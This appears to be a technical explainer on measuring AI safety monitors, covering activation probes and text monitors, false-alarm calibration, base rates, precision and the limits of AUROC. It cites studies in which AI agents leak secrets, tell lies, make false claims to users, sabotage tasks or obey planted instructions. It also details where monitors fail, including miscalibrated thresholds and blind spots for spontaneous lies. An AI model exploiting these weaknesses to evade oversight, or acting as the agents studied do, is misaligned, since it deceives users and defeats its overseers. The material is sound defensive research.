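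If at most 1 percent of 2,000 harmless sessions may trigger an alarm, the limit is 20 sessions, so the threshold goes just above the 21st-highest session score. De Negri and colleagues use this rule for single responses.

A session counts once whether it has one wrong token or 500. The developer doesn't need to know the per-token error rate or how strongly errors cluster, because the session scores already reflect both. But the result applies to sessions like those in the calibration set, and the false-alarm rate can exceed the budget when sessions are longer or more unusual. In one of Gao's tests on AI agents, thresholds meant to flag 10 percent of harmless cases flagged 18.7 to 20.0 percent.

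Calibration also can't improve the scores, so a stricter limit on false alarms lowers recall. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) measured this trade-off in simulated workplaces where one AI agent repeatedly asked another to reveal a secret. A probe on the open model Qwen3-32B read the second agent's activations just before each of its outputs. With a threshold that flagged 5 percent of outputs in control episodes, where nobody asked for the secret, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks. But it also raised an alarm in 30 of the 51 episodes where the agent was asked but never revealed the secret.

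A threshold set per episode reduced those 30 false alarms to 2, but also reduced the leaks caught from 31 to 8. Raghav chose this threshold on the test episodes to show the trade-off, so it might do worse on new episodes.

### Checking every token in very long sessions

Per-episode calibration made Raghav's probe nearly useless, but a better probe can keep most of its recall. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. The researchers built the Iris Cyber Probe for Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe compares a score with a threshold at every token. By the compounding formula, a probe with a per-token error rate of 0.0001 would flag about 85 percent of harmless sessions of 19,200 tokens, the median length in their test set.

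At each token, Iris compresses an activation of 5,120 numbers into 64 and uses those to update a recurrent state of 128 numbers. It learned from about a million labelled chunks of conversation, each containing a distinct request, action or explanation. A language model divided the conversations into chunks and labelled each one separately, unless the label was doubtful. A refusal can therefore count as harmless even when it follows a harmful request.

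Training on chunk labels taught the probe to locate harm. Alfano and colleagues compared chunk labels with whole-session labels, using AUROC restricted to false-positive rates of up to 10 percent and rescaled so that chance is 0.5. The probe scored 0.900 at picking out harmful requests when trained on chunk labels, against 0.641 with session labels. Session labels were slightly better for ranking whole sessions, at 0.958 against 0.947.

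User requests and the model's own work had different ranges of harmless scores, so the team gave each its own reference threshold. The team then moved both thresholds by the same amount until at most 5 percent of the 3,846 harmless validation sessions had any alarm, and repeated this with a limit of 1 percent. The table also shows a small neural network that scores each token separately, with no running state or smoothing.

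| Result | Iris, 5% budget | Iris, 1% budget | No running state, 5% budget | No running state, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 65.0% | 83.3% | 50.3% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 80.2% | 92.7% | 75.7% |
| Harmless test sessions flagged | 5.44% | 0.98% | 5.27% | 0.98% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.09% | 0.65% | 0.03% |

The last row covers 3,217 harmless coding sessions from a separate data set, the longest with 1.02 million tokens. Iris flagged 18 of them (0.56 percent) at thresholds fixed in advance. This is the best evidence that per-token monitoring can work even though errors compound. A monitor can check hundreds of thousands of tokens in a session without a false alarm if its threshold is set using whole sessions and its scores separate harmful from harmless text well enough.

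The probe without a running state did almost as well at the session level. Calibration and training therefore seem to account for most of the low false-alarm rate, and the recurrent state mainly helps to locate the harm. Locating it matters if the service is meant to stop a particular action. Of the 2,828 harmful test sessions, Iris raised no alarm in 168. Its first alarm came before the first harmful chunk in 279 sessions, within it in 1,586 and after it in 795. A session can therefore count as caught even if the first harmful step has already happened.

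The false-alarm rate also depended heavily on the kind of session. With the 5 percent budget, Iris flagged 6.93 percent of harmless sessions from deployment data, and 9.64 and 19.30 percent of those in two sets from outside suppliers, though the 19.30 percent figure is very uncertain. Ordinary coding sessions were much easier to classify than the harmless sessions in the main test, so the 0.56 percent figure may not apply to a service with many security professionals.

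The tests cover very long harmful sessions less well. In the synthetic part of the test set, detection got worse as more text preceded a chunk, and only 29 sessions reached 128,000 preceding tokens. The coding sessions contain no known attacks, so they don't help measure detection in long harmful sessions.

The labels are another source of doubt. The same procedure labelled the training and test data, so any consistent mistake by the judging model would count as a correct answer. At the 5 percent budget, Iris flagged 10.83 percent of all chunks labelled harmless. Most of these alarms came from sessions that also contained harm, where the rate was 21.0 percent, compared with 0.80 percent in wholly harmless sessions. When the researchers read some of the flagged chunks from harmful sessions, many appeared to be harmful.

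Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on Beam. Of 15,507 attempts, 1,282 had succeeded, and Iris flagged all but 87 of those by the end of the response. The attacking system had received no feedback from the probe, so the replay doesn't measure how well Iris would resist someone trying to evade it.

If the invented service handled 100 million sessions a day and they resembled the ordinary coding sessions, Iris would flag about 560,000 harmless sessions a day at the 5 percent budget. At the 1 percent budget it would flag about 90,000, but at that budget it missed 35 percent of harmful chunks on the main test set.

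## Allowing for how rare the failure is

Whether half a million false alarms a day is acceptable depends on how many real attacks there are to catch. That many might be tolerable if the monitor also caught half a million attacks, but they would be hard to justify if the day's traffic held only a few hundred.

For the invented service, we now make the generous assumption that the false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 applies to each exchange rather than each token. With 99 percent recall, this is the earlier monitor A, which was 99.99 percent accurate per exchange and had 990 hits, 10 misses and about 100,000 false alarms a day. Only 990 of its roughly 101,000 daily alarms are real, so its precision is just under 1 percent. The 10 daily misses add up to 3,650 a year.

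### Deriving precision from three rates

Write N for the number of exchanges, π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Then

hits = N × π × r

false alarms = N × (1 − π) × f

Dividing hits by all alarms cancels N and leaves

precision = πr ÷ (πr + (1 − π)f)

This is a case of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. It is easier to see what is going on in the ratio of hits to false alarms:

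hits ÷ false alarms = (π ÷ (1 − π)) × (r ÷ f)

The first factor is the odds of harm before the monitor runs, here 1 to 999,999. The second is how many times more often the monitor flags a harmful exchange than a harmless one, here 0.99 ÷ 0.0001 = 9,900. Multiplying them gives about one real alarm for every 101 false ones. After an alarm, the probability of harm is nearly 10,000 times higher than before, but it has risen only from one in a million to about 1 percent.

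The next table changes one rate at a time.

| Change to the invented service | False alarms a day | Precision | Misses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 0.98% | 3,650 |
| Recall falls to 50% | 100,000 | 0.50% | 182,500 |
| Recall rises to 99.99% | 100,000 | 0.99% | 37 |
| False-positive rate falls to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 9.0% | 3,650 |
| False-positive rate falls to 1 in a million | 1,000 | 49.7% | 3,650 |
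| Base rate rises to 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 9.0% | 36,500 |
| Base rate falls to 1 in 10 million | 100,000 | 0.10% | 365 |

Raising recall from 99 to 99.99 percent prevents 99 of every 100 misses but raises precision by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Lowering the false-positive rate raises precision but doesn't prevent misses. For half of all alarms to be real, f must be about πr, so a monitor for one-in-a-million failures needs a false-positive rate of about one in a million.

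The number of misses and the monitor's precision both depend on the base rate. If the service bans its worst users and harmful exchanges become ten times rarer, misses and precision both fall about tenfold, although the monitor hasn't changed. Precision can therefore drop because the service has become safer. The base rate is also hard to measure for rare failures, and a tenfold error in the assumed rate puts both figures off by a factor of about ten.

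Developers can rarely adjust recall and the false-positive rate separately, because both depend on the threshold. If harmful sessions are rare, lowering the Iris probe's false-positive limit from 5 percent to 1 percent multiplies precision by 4.7 but makes misses 3.4 times as common.

### Why people overlook the base rate

Most people assume that an alarm from a very accurate monitor is probably right. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1980) describes the underlying error as a tendency to ignore base rates in favour of information about the particular case, when people should combine the two. The experiments are in a research report with the same title (Bar-Hillel, 1977).

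In the best-known problem, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city, 85 percent of cabs are Blue and 15 percent are Green. A witness says the cab was Green, and tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80 percent of the time. Out of 100 such accidents, 15 would involve a Green cab, and the witness would say "Green" in 12 of them. The other 85 would involve a Blue cab, and the witness would wrongly say "Green" in 17. The chance that the cab was Green is therefore 12 out of 29, or 41 percent. Across three studies with 147 people, the median and most common answers were both 80 percent.

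Bar-Hillel gave about 45 problems of this kind to roughly 1,500 people, most of them sitting the entrance exam of the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. Rewording the cab problem or changing the order of the facts made little difference. Most people who heard two conflicting witnesses settled on a figure in between, so they were able to combine two pieces of evidence. Her explanation is that people rank information by how relevant it seems and base their answer on the most relevant item. The witness's report seems more relevant than the percentages because it is about this particular cab rather than cabs in general.

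To test this, she turned the base rate into a fact about a particular object. One of two motors had caused 85 percent of a pumping station's past breakdowns, and a fallible device now pointed to the other motor. The numbers were the same as in the cab problem, and the median answer was 40 percent, which is almost exactly right. But individual answers varied widely, and other stories with the same structure produced quite different medians.

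If Bar-Hillel is right, people who use monitors are prone to ignore the base rate, because an alarm concerns one exchange and the base rate concerns all the traffic. An accuracy figure reported alone doesn't include the base rate. Bar-Hillel cites a 1973 experiment in which Hammerton left it out of a similar problem, and the participants showed no awareness that anything essential was missing.

In 1955, Meehl and Rosen pointed out that designers of psychological tests judged the tests by how many cases they caught and neglected how common the condition was. This error did not yet have a name. Kahneman and Tversky ran the first controlled experiments on it in 1973.

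Computer security software that searches system logs for break-ins has the same problem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) starts with a medical test that is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1 percent chance of being ill. The invented service has the same precision because its false-positive rate is 100 times lower than the medical test's, but the failure it looks for is also 100 times rarer than the disease.

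Axelsson then imagines a small network that writes a million log records a day. It suffers two intrusions a day, which is Axelsson's guess, and each leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught everything would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With 70 percent recall and the same false-positive rate, 58 percent would be real. Axelsson concludes that false alarms limit such a system more than missed intrusions do. Several detectors with published results had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high for this network, although the best came close to the required rate.

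Low precision also affects the people who respond to alarms. Axelsson took studies of operators in power stations and factories to suggest that most would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false, though no one had run the equivalent experiment in intrusion detection. On the invented service, 99 percent of alarms are false. If staff came to dismiss half of the real alarms along with the false ones, effective recall would drop from 99 to 49.5 percent, however well the probe did in tests. Intruders can exploit this. Axelsson repeats security lore, citing a 1948 source, that the best time to attack an alarm system is during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

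The lack of an alarm looks reassuring even when the monitor is poor, because harmful exchanges are so rare. On the invented service, only one in 100 million exchanges that the monitor passes is harmful, but even without a monitor the figure would be only one in a million.

### What happens to precision in real data

Operators can rarely check the formula against known truth, because anyone who could recognise every false alarm would not need the detector. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) uses financial data that make this check possible. A program scanned stock-futures prices for sudden moves and treated each one as the sign of an economic announcement. Official calendars showed which announcements had taken place.

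The program ran on three sets of dates. On the Federal Reserve's meeting days, every date had an announcement, so false alarms were impossible and precision was 100 percent. On the first Fridays of each month, 82 percent of dates had an announcement, and precision was 91 percent. On a much larger set of business days, only 10.5 percent had one, and precision was 18.3 percent. Averaging the first two results would have given an estimate of 95.5 percent for the third set. The formula gives 17.7 percent, using the recall measured on the third set and a false-positive rate of 36 percent calculated from the program's rule.

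In a case closer to AI monitoring, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026, *HALLMARK*) tested tools that look for fabricated references in academic papers, a growing problem as authors use language models to write. One tool, GPT-5.1 working without looking anything up, caught 83.7 percent of the fabricated references and wrongly flagged 41.1 percent of the real ones. About 54 percent of the references in that test set were fabricated, so its precision there was about 71 percent. At a base rate of 2 percent, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, its precision falls to 4.0 percent.

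In a batch of 10,000 references with 200 fabricated ones, the measured rates lead to these results:

| Tool | Fabricated, caught | Fabricated, missed | Real, flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bibtex-updater | 164 | 36 | 500 | 24.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 105 | 490 | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 181 | 19 | 1,509 | 10.7% |
| DOI lookup only | 44 | 156 | 421 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 167 | 33 | 4,028 | 4.0% |
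| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 182 | 18 | 6,880 | 2.6% |

The tool with the fewest false alarms only checks whether a reference's DOI, its permanent identifier, leads anywhere. It is not the most precise tool, because it also catches very few fabrications. The order of the tools by precision depends on the ratio of recall to false-positive rate, r ÷ f. The base rate doesn't affect this ratio, so changing it would change every tool's precision but not the order. Ranking by precision can favor tools with low recall. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks second even though it misses more than half of the fabrications.

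These figures are approximate. Kim and colleagues wrote bibtex-updater while designing the test, and treat its result as an upper bound. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. The 2 percent base rate is also an assumption, and probably high. The company GPTZero found fabricated references in 53 of 4,841 papers (1.1 percent) accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and the share of individual references that are fabricated must be far smaller. At a base rate of 0.5 percent, GPT-5.1's precision would be 1.0 percent.

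A detector's precision depends on the kind of harmless traffic it sees as well as the amount. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that read an AI agent's record of tool use and judge whether planted instructions have taken it over. If 2 percent of sessions were attacks, one of the detectors would have a precision of 7.6 percent, or 12.2 false alarms for each real one. If 0.1 percent were attacks, its precision would be 0.4 percent. This detector flagged 11.8 percent of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7 percent of the harmless sessions included as hard cases, so at a 2 percent attack rate its precision would be 11.7 percent if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9 percent if all were hard. A single false-positive rate is an average over some mixture of harmless cases, and that mixture differs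 from one service to another.

Abbasi and colleagues also looked at eleven published evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can foresee unethical behaviour from a partial record of events, does better by reporting the miss rate alongside the precision at a stated base rate of 8 percent. It calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25 percent of cases and has a precision of at least 70 percent. No model it tested met both criteria. At a base rate of 8 percent, a monitor with 75 percent recall could meet them with a false-positive rate of up to 2.8 percent. At a base rate of one in a million, the same monitor would need a false-positive rate of at most about 3 in 10 million.

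### From missed failures to expected harm

Neither precision nor the number of misses settles whether a monitor is good enough, because some failures are far worse than others. The expected harm that gets past a monitor is

expected harm a year = failures a year × miss rate × harm per failure

Suppose each harmful exchange on the invented service is a fraudulent payment of $500. There are 365,000 a year, so without a monitor the losses would be $182.5 million. A monitor with 99 percent recall would miss 1 percent of these payments, so the losses would be 365,000 × 0.01 × $500, or about $1.8 million.

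The service also has 36.5 million false alarms a year, which would cost $36.5 million if each one cost $1 in staff time and customer annoyance. The monitor would still be well worth having, even though 99 percent of its alarms are false. It would stop paying for itself only if a false alarm cost more than about $4.95, which is $500 divided by the 101 false alarms for each real one.

At these costs, raising recall to 99.99 percent would save another $1.8 million a year, while cutting the false-positive rate tenfold would save nearly $33 million. If each failure instead did $10 million of damage, the 3,650 misses would cost $36.5 billion a year, and recall would matter far more than any saving on false alarms. For checking references, Kim and colleagues similarly recommend a low false-positive rate when reviewers' time is the constraint, and high recall when a fabrication in print would be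 much worse than an extra check. Gao also bases the choice of threshold on the benefit of detections minus the cost of false alarms and of running the monitor.

An operator can also start with the number of misses it is willing to accept. If F failures occur in a year and at most T may get through,

required recall = 1 − T ÷ F

| Tolerable misses on the invented service | Required recall |
|---|---|
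| 3,650 a year | 99% |
| 365 a year | 99.9% |
| 12 a year | 99.9967% |
| 1 a year | 99.99973% |
| 1 in ten years | 99.999973% |

If the base rate were ten times lower, keeping misses to 12 a year would require a recall of only 99.967 percent. Reducing the number of attempts therefore improves safety as much as reducing the miss rate by the same factor.

Engineers in the chemical industry work this way when they use layer of protection analysis. They estimate how often an accident would still happen with all the safeguards in place and compare this with a target frequency (Health and Safety Laboratory, 2016). For safeguards that have to act no more than once a year, the British safety regulator HSE uses the "probability of failure on demand", which corresponds to the miss rate. For safeguards that act more often, it uses failures per hour. The invented monitor is in the second group because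 it faces 1,000 harmful exchanges a day, and it fails about 0.4 times an hour.

### When a single miss is unacceptable

The average loss is a good enough measure for the fraudulent payments because each loss is limited. The service can refund the customer, and losses will be similar from year to year. But if a missed exchange could give someone the last piece of information needed to release a nerve agent, the harm can't be undone, so the operator needs to know the chance of even one such miss.

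An average of one miss a year doesn't mean exactly one every year. If misses are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − e^(−T)

where T is the average number and e is about 2.718. For T = 1 this is 63 percent. To bring it down to 1 percent, T must be about 0.01, and on the invented service that takes a recall of 99.9999973 percent, or one miss in about 36 million harmful exchanges. With 99.99 percent recall and 37 expected misses, a year without any would be practically impossible. Misses that share a cause would come in clusters, which makes a clean year more likely but a bad year worse.

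Most people who obtain dangerous instructions may lack the materials or skill to use them, so not every miss leads to a disaster. If one miss in 100,000 ended in catastrophe, 3,650 misses a year would mean one catastrophe about every 27 years on average, and 99.99 percent recall would lengthen that to about 2,700 years. The one in 100,000 rate is purely an assumption, and a rate ten times higher would make both intervals ten times shorter.

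Aviation regulators set a different probability limit for each level of failure severity. According to *AC 25.1309-1*, an encyclopedia article on the official US guidance, a "major" failure of an aircraft system must have an average probability below 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, and a catastrophic one below 1 in a billion. Under the regulation itself, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a catastrophic failure also "must not result from a single failure". A service that relied on one probe to prevent a catastrophe would break such a rule however high the probe's recall, because a single miss would be enough to allow the catastrophe.

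## Reading the figures published for probes

A probe's precision depends on the base rate and on its recall and false-positive rate at the threshold in use, but papers about probes often lead with other figures. Some report a measure averaged over all thresholds, and others report recall at a false-positive rate far higher than a large service could accept.

### Four common measures

AUROC, also called AUC, is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. A tie counts as half:

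AUROC = P(S₊ > S₋) + ½ P(S₊ = S₋)

Here S₊ is the harmful case's score and S₋ is the harmless one's. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The name is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which plots recall against false-positive rate, with one point for each threshold.

AUROC covers false-positive rates from 0 to 100 percent, so the range below 1 percent can add at most 0.01 to it. A probe that caught no harmful exchanges below a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, and all of them above it, would have an AUROC of 0.9999. On the invented service, the operator would have to accept at least 100,000 false alarms a day for that probe to catch anything harmful.

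AUROC does put a limit on how bad a threshold can be. Every harmless case that the monitor flags has a higher score than every harmful case that it misses, and each such pair lowers AUROC. Therefore

miss rate × false-positive rate ≤ 1 − AUROC

An AUROC of 0.98 guarantees at least 80 percent recall at a false-positive rate of 10 percent, but no minimum recall at a rate of 1 percent. Guaranteeing 99 percent recall at a false-positive rate of one in a million requires an AUROC of at least 0.99999999.

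Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless cases that the monitor passes. A rule that never raises an alarm gets 50 percent, so it avoids the worst problem with ordinary accuracy. But balanced accuracy gives harmful and harmless cases equal weight, however rare the harmful ones are. On the invented service, a change of one percentage point in recall affects 10 harmful exchanges a day, while the same change in the false positive rate affects 10 million harmless ones, yet each changes balanced accuracy by half a point.

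Recall at 1 percent false positives describes a single operating point, which is closer to what an operator needs. For the invented service, though, 1 percent means 10 million false alarms a day. Recall at a stricter threshold can't be higher and may be lower, but this figure doesn't show by how much.

The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the monitor's precision averaged over all levels of recall. Unlike the other three measures, it depends on the base rate in the test set. Random scores give an area equal to that base rate, so an area of 0.5 is poor if half the test cases are harmful but excellent if only 1 in 1,000 is.

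### Two monitors with the same AUROC

Suppose monitors C and D score every case from 0 to 3. Their score distributions are the same for harmless cases but different for harmful ones. Each full block stands for about 10 percent of the cases in its column.

| Score | Harmless cases, C and D | Harmful cases, C | Harmful cases, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% | █████████ 90% |
| 2 | ▏ 1% | 0% | 0% |
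| 1 | █ 9% | ██████████ 100% | 0% |
| 0 | █████████ 90% | 0% | █ 10% |

With C, a harmful case always scores 1. It scores higher than 90 percent of harmless cases and ties with 9 percent, so AUROC is 0.90 + 0.045 = 0.945. With D, nine in ten harmful cases score higher than every harmless case, and the tenth ties with 90 percent of harmless cases. AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.45, which is also 0.945.

| Measure | C | D |
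|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Balanced accuracy at the best threshold | 95% | 95% |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 0% | 90% |
| Precision-recall area, with ten harmless cases per harmful one | 0.50 | 0.91 |

D could catch 900 of the invented service's 1,000 daily harmful exchanges without a false alarm, but C couldn't catch any without flagging 100 million harmless ones. C would be the better choice for an operator who can recheck 10 percent of all traffic, because it would then catch all 1,000 harmful exchanges, while D would always miss 100.

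### A threshold set on unrelated chat

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues published *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, which reports AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999. They trained linear probes on activations from paired prompts, one instructing the model to be honest and the other to deceive. They then chose a threshold meant to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat responses from the Alpaca data set. At that threshold the probe caught 96 percent of the deceptive responses in a set of role-playing scenarios.

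The probe catches 96 percent of lies and wrongly flags 1 percent of responses in chat that has nothing to do with deception. An honest answer from a model under pressure to lie may be much harder to tell from a lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes of this type give false positives on non-deceptive responses even in straightforward scenarios.

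The 96 percent also depended on a threshold that was mistakenly set by token instead of by response. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe at the UK AI Security Institute. The described method averages the token scores in each response and should set the threshold so that 1 percent of responses exceed it. The released code instead pooled the tokens from all the chat responses and set the threshold so that 1 percent of tokens exceeded it. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold by response, recall on the role-playing scenarios fell to 73.2 percent, so the probe missed nearly seven times as many deceptive responses as before.

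The correction changed only the threshold, so recall fell because the threshold rose. The original threshold must therefore have flagged more than 1 percent of the chat responses. This could happen if high scores were common in short responses, which contribute few tokens to the pool. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noted that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could change recall a great deal.

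The evidence shows that instructed deception leaves a strong linear signal in these scenarios. When its threshold is set to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat responses, the probe detects about three-quarters of the deception.

A probe can also keep much of its ranking ability while its threshold stops working. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and trained a new probe of this type for each one. The median balanced accuracy was 0.52, barely above chance, compared with 0.85 when they prompted the original models to lie. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. Lies still tended to score higher than honest answers, but the threshold chosen on Alpaca was in the wrong place to separate the two.

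### Which cases were in the test

A probe can have a nearly perfect AUROC because the harmless cases in the test were too easy to tell from the harmful ones. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) examines a probe meant to detect instructions that an attacker has planted in material seen by a computer-using agent. Its AUROC was 0.998 when the harmless cases contained nothing unusual, but 0.489, no better than chance, when planted instructions were compared with scrambled content. The probe had probably learned to detect anything unusual, whether or not it was an attack.

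A probe's published accuracy also depends on the mix of harmful cases in the test. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested a detector on thousands of deceptive responses, most of which the model gave because it had been instructed to deceive. The detector separated these from truthful responses almost perfectly but barely recognised lies told without such an instruction. In the larger of the two models, which has 70 billion parameters, only 122 of 2,928 deceptive responses were given without the instruction.

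Because AUROC is an average over the harmful cases, a small group has little effect on it. If a detector ranked all the instructed lies perfectly and the 122 spontaneous ones at random, its overall AUROC would be 0.958 × 1 + 0.042 × 0.5 = 0.979. A company that wanted to catch spontaneous lies would learn almost nothing from that number.

### High AUROC with modest recall

McKenzie and colleagues report both AUROC and recall at a stated false-positive rate for their probes that detect high-stakes conversations. The best designs had a mean AUROC above 0.91 across six test sets, about as good as language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the best probe caught 43 percent of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55 percent. Someone who saw only the AUROC might wrongly think the probe was right 91 percent of the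 time.

Half the test cases were high-stakes, so with 43 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate, about 98 percent of alarms on the test data would be real. At the same rates, only about one alarm in 23,000 would be real if the target were as rare as the invented service's harmful exchanges. Many other failures are not much more common than those exchanges, though high-stakes conversations are.

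The test cases were also clearer than ordinary traffic. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each conversation's stakes from 1 to 10, then discarded those rated 4 to 7 and those it could not rate confidently. A deployed monitor has to classify the unclear cases too. Even on simple requests, a single word could cause an error. The probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes until the researchers deleted "emergency".

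The paper concludes that the probes could not serve as standalone monitors where false positives directly affect users. McKenzie and colleagues report in a summary on the forum LessWrong that adding 256 labelled examples from the target data raised mean AUROC above 0.97. AUROC alone can't show how much of that improvement would remain at a strict threshold.

Recall can change very quickly with the false-positive rate. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, tested probes on records of AI agents doing everyday tasks such as returning a purchase. One probe looked for false claims in the agent's reports to the user. Its AUROC was 0.979, and it gave the following results on 37 runs with a false claim:

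| False-positive rate per turn | Runs caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 | 18.9% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 | 56.8% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues counted the recall in this table by run but the false positives by turn, and runs averaged 16 turns. By Gao's limits for repeated chances, a 1 percent rate per turn could mean that anywhere from 1 to 16 percent of honest runs trigger an alarm. If the AUROC describes the same runs, it narrows this range. It is 0.021 below 1, so the share of honest runs flagged times the share of dishonest runs missed can be at most 0.021. At the strictest threshold the probe missed 81.1 percent of the dishonest runs, so it flagged at most 0.021 ÷ 0.811, or 2.6 percent, of the honest ones.

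AUROC can also understate how good a probe is. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared probes for sabotage and deception with other monitors, including one that used the language model Kimi K3. At a 1 percent false positive rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the misbehaviour began than any of the other monitors. The gap in AUROC was smaller on SHADE-Arena, one of the two settings.

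AUROC is the right choice for some research questions. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) uses it to study how well different kinds of lies separate in a model's activations, and leaves strict false-positive limits to future work. This approach can show that a signal exists, but not whether an alarm based on it would be useful.

### "Reliable" with a handful of examples

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) use "reliable" in a narrower sense than an operator might expect. The work, which they presented at a 2025 workshop, is about how to train a probe when developers have many examples of normal behaviour but only a few of the failure. They tested this on spam emails and on dishonest answers from a language model.

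With 1 to 10 examples of spam, training probes on all 1,750 harmless emails worked better than training them on equal numbers of spam and harmless emails. For the five best probe designs, AUROC rose by an average of 0.045, and recall at a 1 percent false positive rate rose by 9.3 percentage points. For detecting dishonest answers, the gains were 0.055 and 3.4 percentage points.

Half the cases in each test set were positive. This doesn't distort AUROC or recall at 1 percent false positives, but the test can't show how precise the probes would be when failures are rare. A bigger concern is that Tyagi and Heimersheim removed emails that the underlying model misclassified when prompted directly. They did this to separate the probe's performance from the model's mistakes, but a monitor in real use would also have to classify such emails.

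When the researchers applied the probes to text messages instead of emails, the extra harmless emails in training raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall at the strict threshold by 3.1 points. A developer who chose the training method by AUROC would have picked the one that caught less spam at that threshold.

The experiments support using plentiful normal data to make up for scarce examples of a failure, at least on tasks like these. They don't show that a probe trained on three examples is reliable enough to protect a service. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that spam is a simple concept for modern language models and that success in detecting it doesn't guarantee success in detecting complex misalignment.

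### A robot monitor with an AUROC of 0.972

OpenVLA is a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran it in simulation and covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle. This cut successful runs from 57 to 17 out of 100. A linear probe then scored every step of the failed runs and was meant to pick out the last 15 or so before the failure.

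Its AUROC was 0.972, which is easy to misread as a claim that it predicts 97 percent of failures. The area under its precision-recall curve was 0.352, meaning that, averaged over recall levels, only about a third of the steps it flagged were close to a failure. That is still far better than chance. The base rate was probably around 3 percent, since a ranking with an AUROC of just 0.585 had a precision-recall area of 0.035 in the same test.

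Mahato and Ren also set a threshold from the scores on runs with an unaltered camera image. With that threshold, the probe raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per unaltered run. Some may have been justified, since 43 of the 100 unaltered runs in the main experiment failed. Warnings were active for only 2.63 percent of the steps, but a robot that stopped for every warning would stop about three times in an average run.

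The training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. The AUROC therefore measures how well the probe separates steps in runs that nearly repeat its training runs. Mahato and Ren call this "retrospective separability" and do not claim that the probe can predict failures in new runs.

### Gao's audit of four settings

Gao compared monitors' rankings with their alarms across four kinds of task. For each kind, Gao tested one monitor that used the visible text and other records, one that used activations, and one that used both. Gao set the alarm thresholds on separate harmless cases so that, with 95 percent confidence, no more than 5 or 10 percent of similar harmless cases would trigger an alarm.

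The high-stakes setting used the data from McKenzie and colleagues. In the refusal setting, the monitor predicted, before a small Llama model had written anything, whether it would refuse a request. In the hijacking setting, an agent had just read a tool result with planted instructions, and the monitor predicted whether the agent would follow them. In the last setting, the monitor predicted whether an agent working in customer-management software would fail its task.

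| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | Recall, 5% threshold | Recall, 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes input | Text | 0.940 | 37.8% | 66.6% |
| | Activations | 0.945 | 50.0% | 64.6% |
| | Both | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| Refusal | Text | 0.899 | 61.3% | 74.1% |
| | Activations | 0.934 | 71.9% | 77.8% |
| | Both | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% |
| Hijacked agent | Text | 0.786 | 5.3% | 57.9% |
| | Activations, last token | 0.803 | 5.3% | 52.6% |
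| | Both | 0.799 | 2.6% | 57.9% |
| | Activations, average | 0.922 | 0% | 10.5% |
| Failed web task | All three | 0.850–0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

The monitor that averaged activations had the highest AUROC in the hijacking setting, but at its 5 percent threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instructions at least once. It also raised no false alarms, because it flagged nothing in this test.

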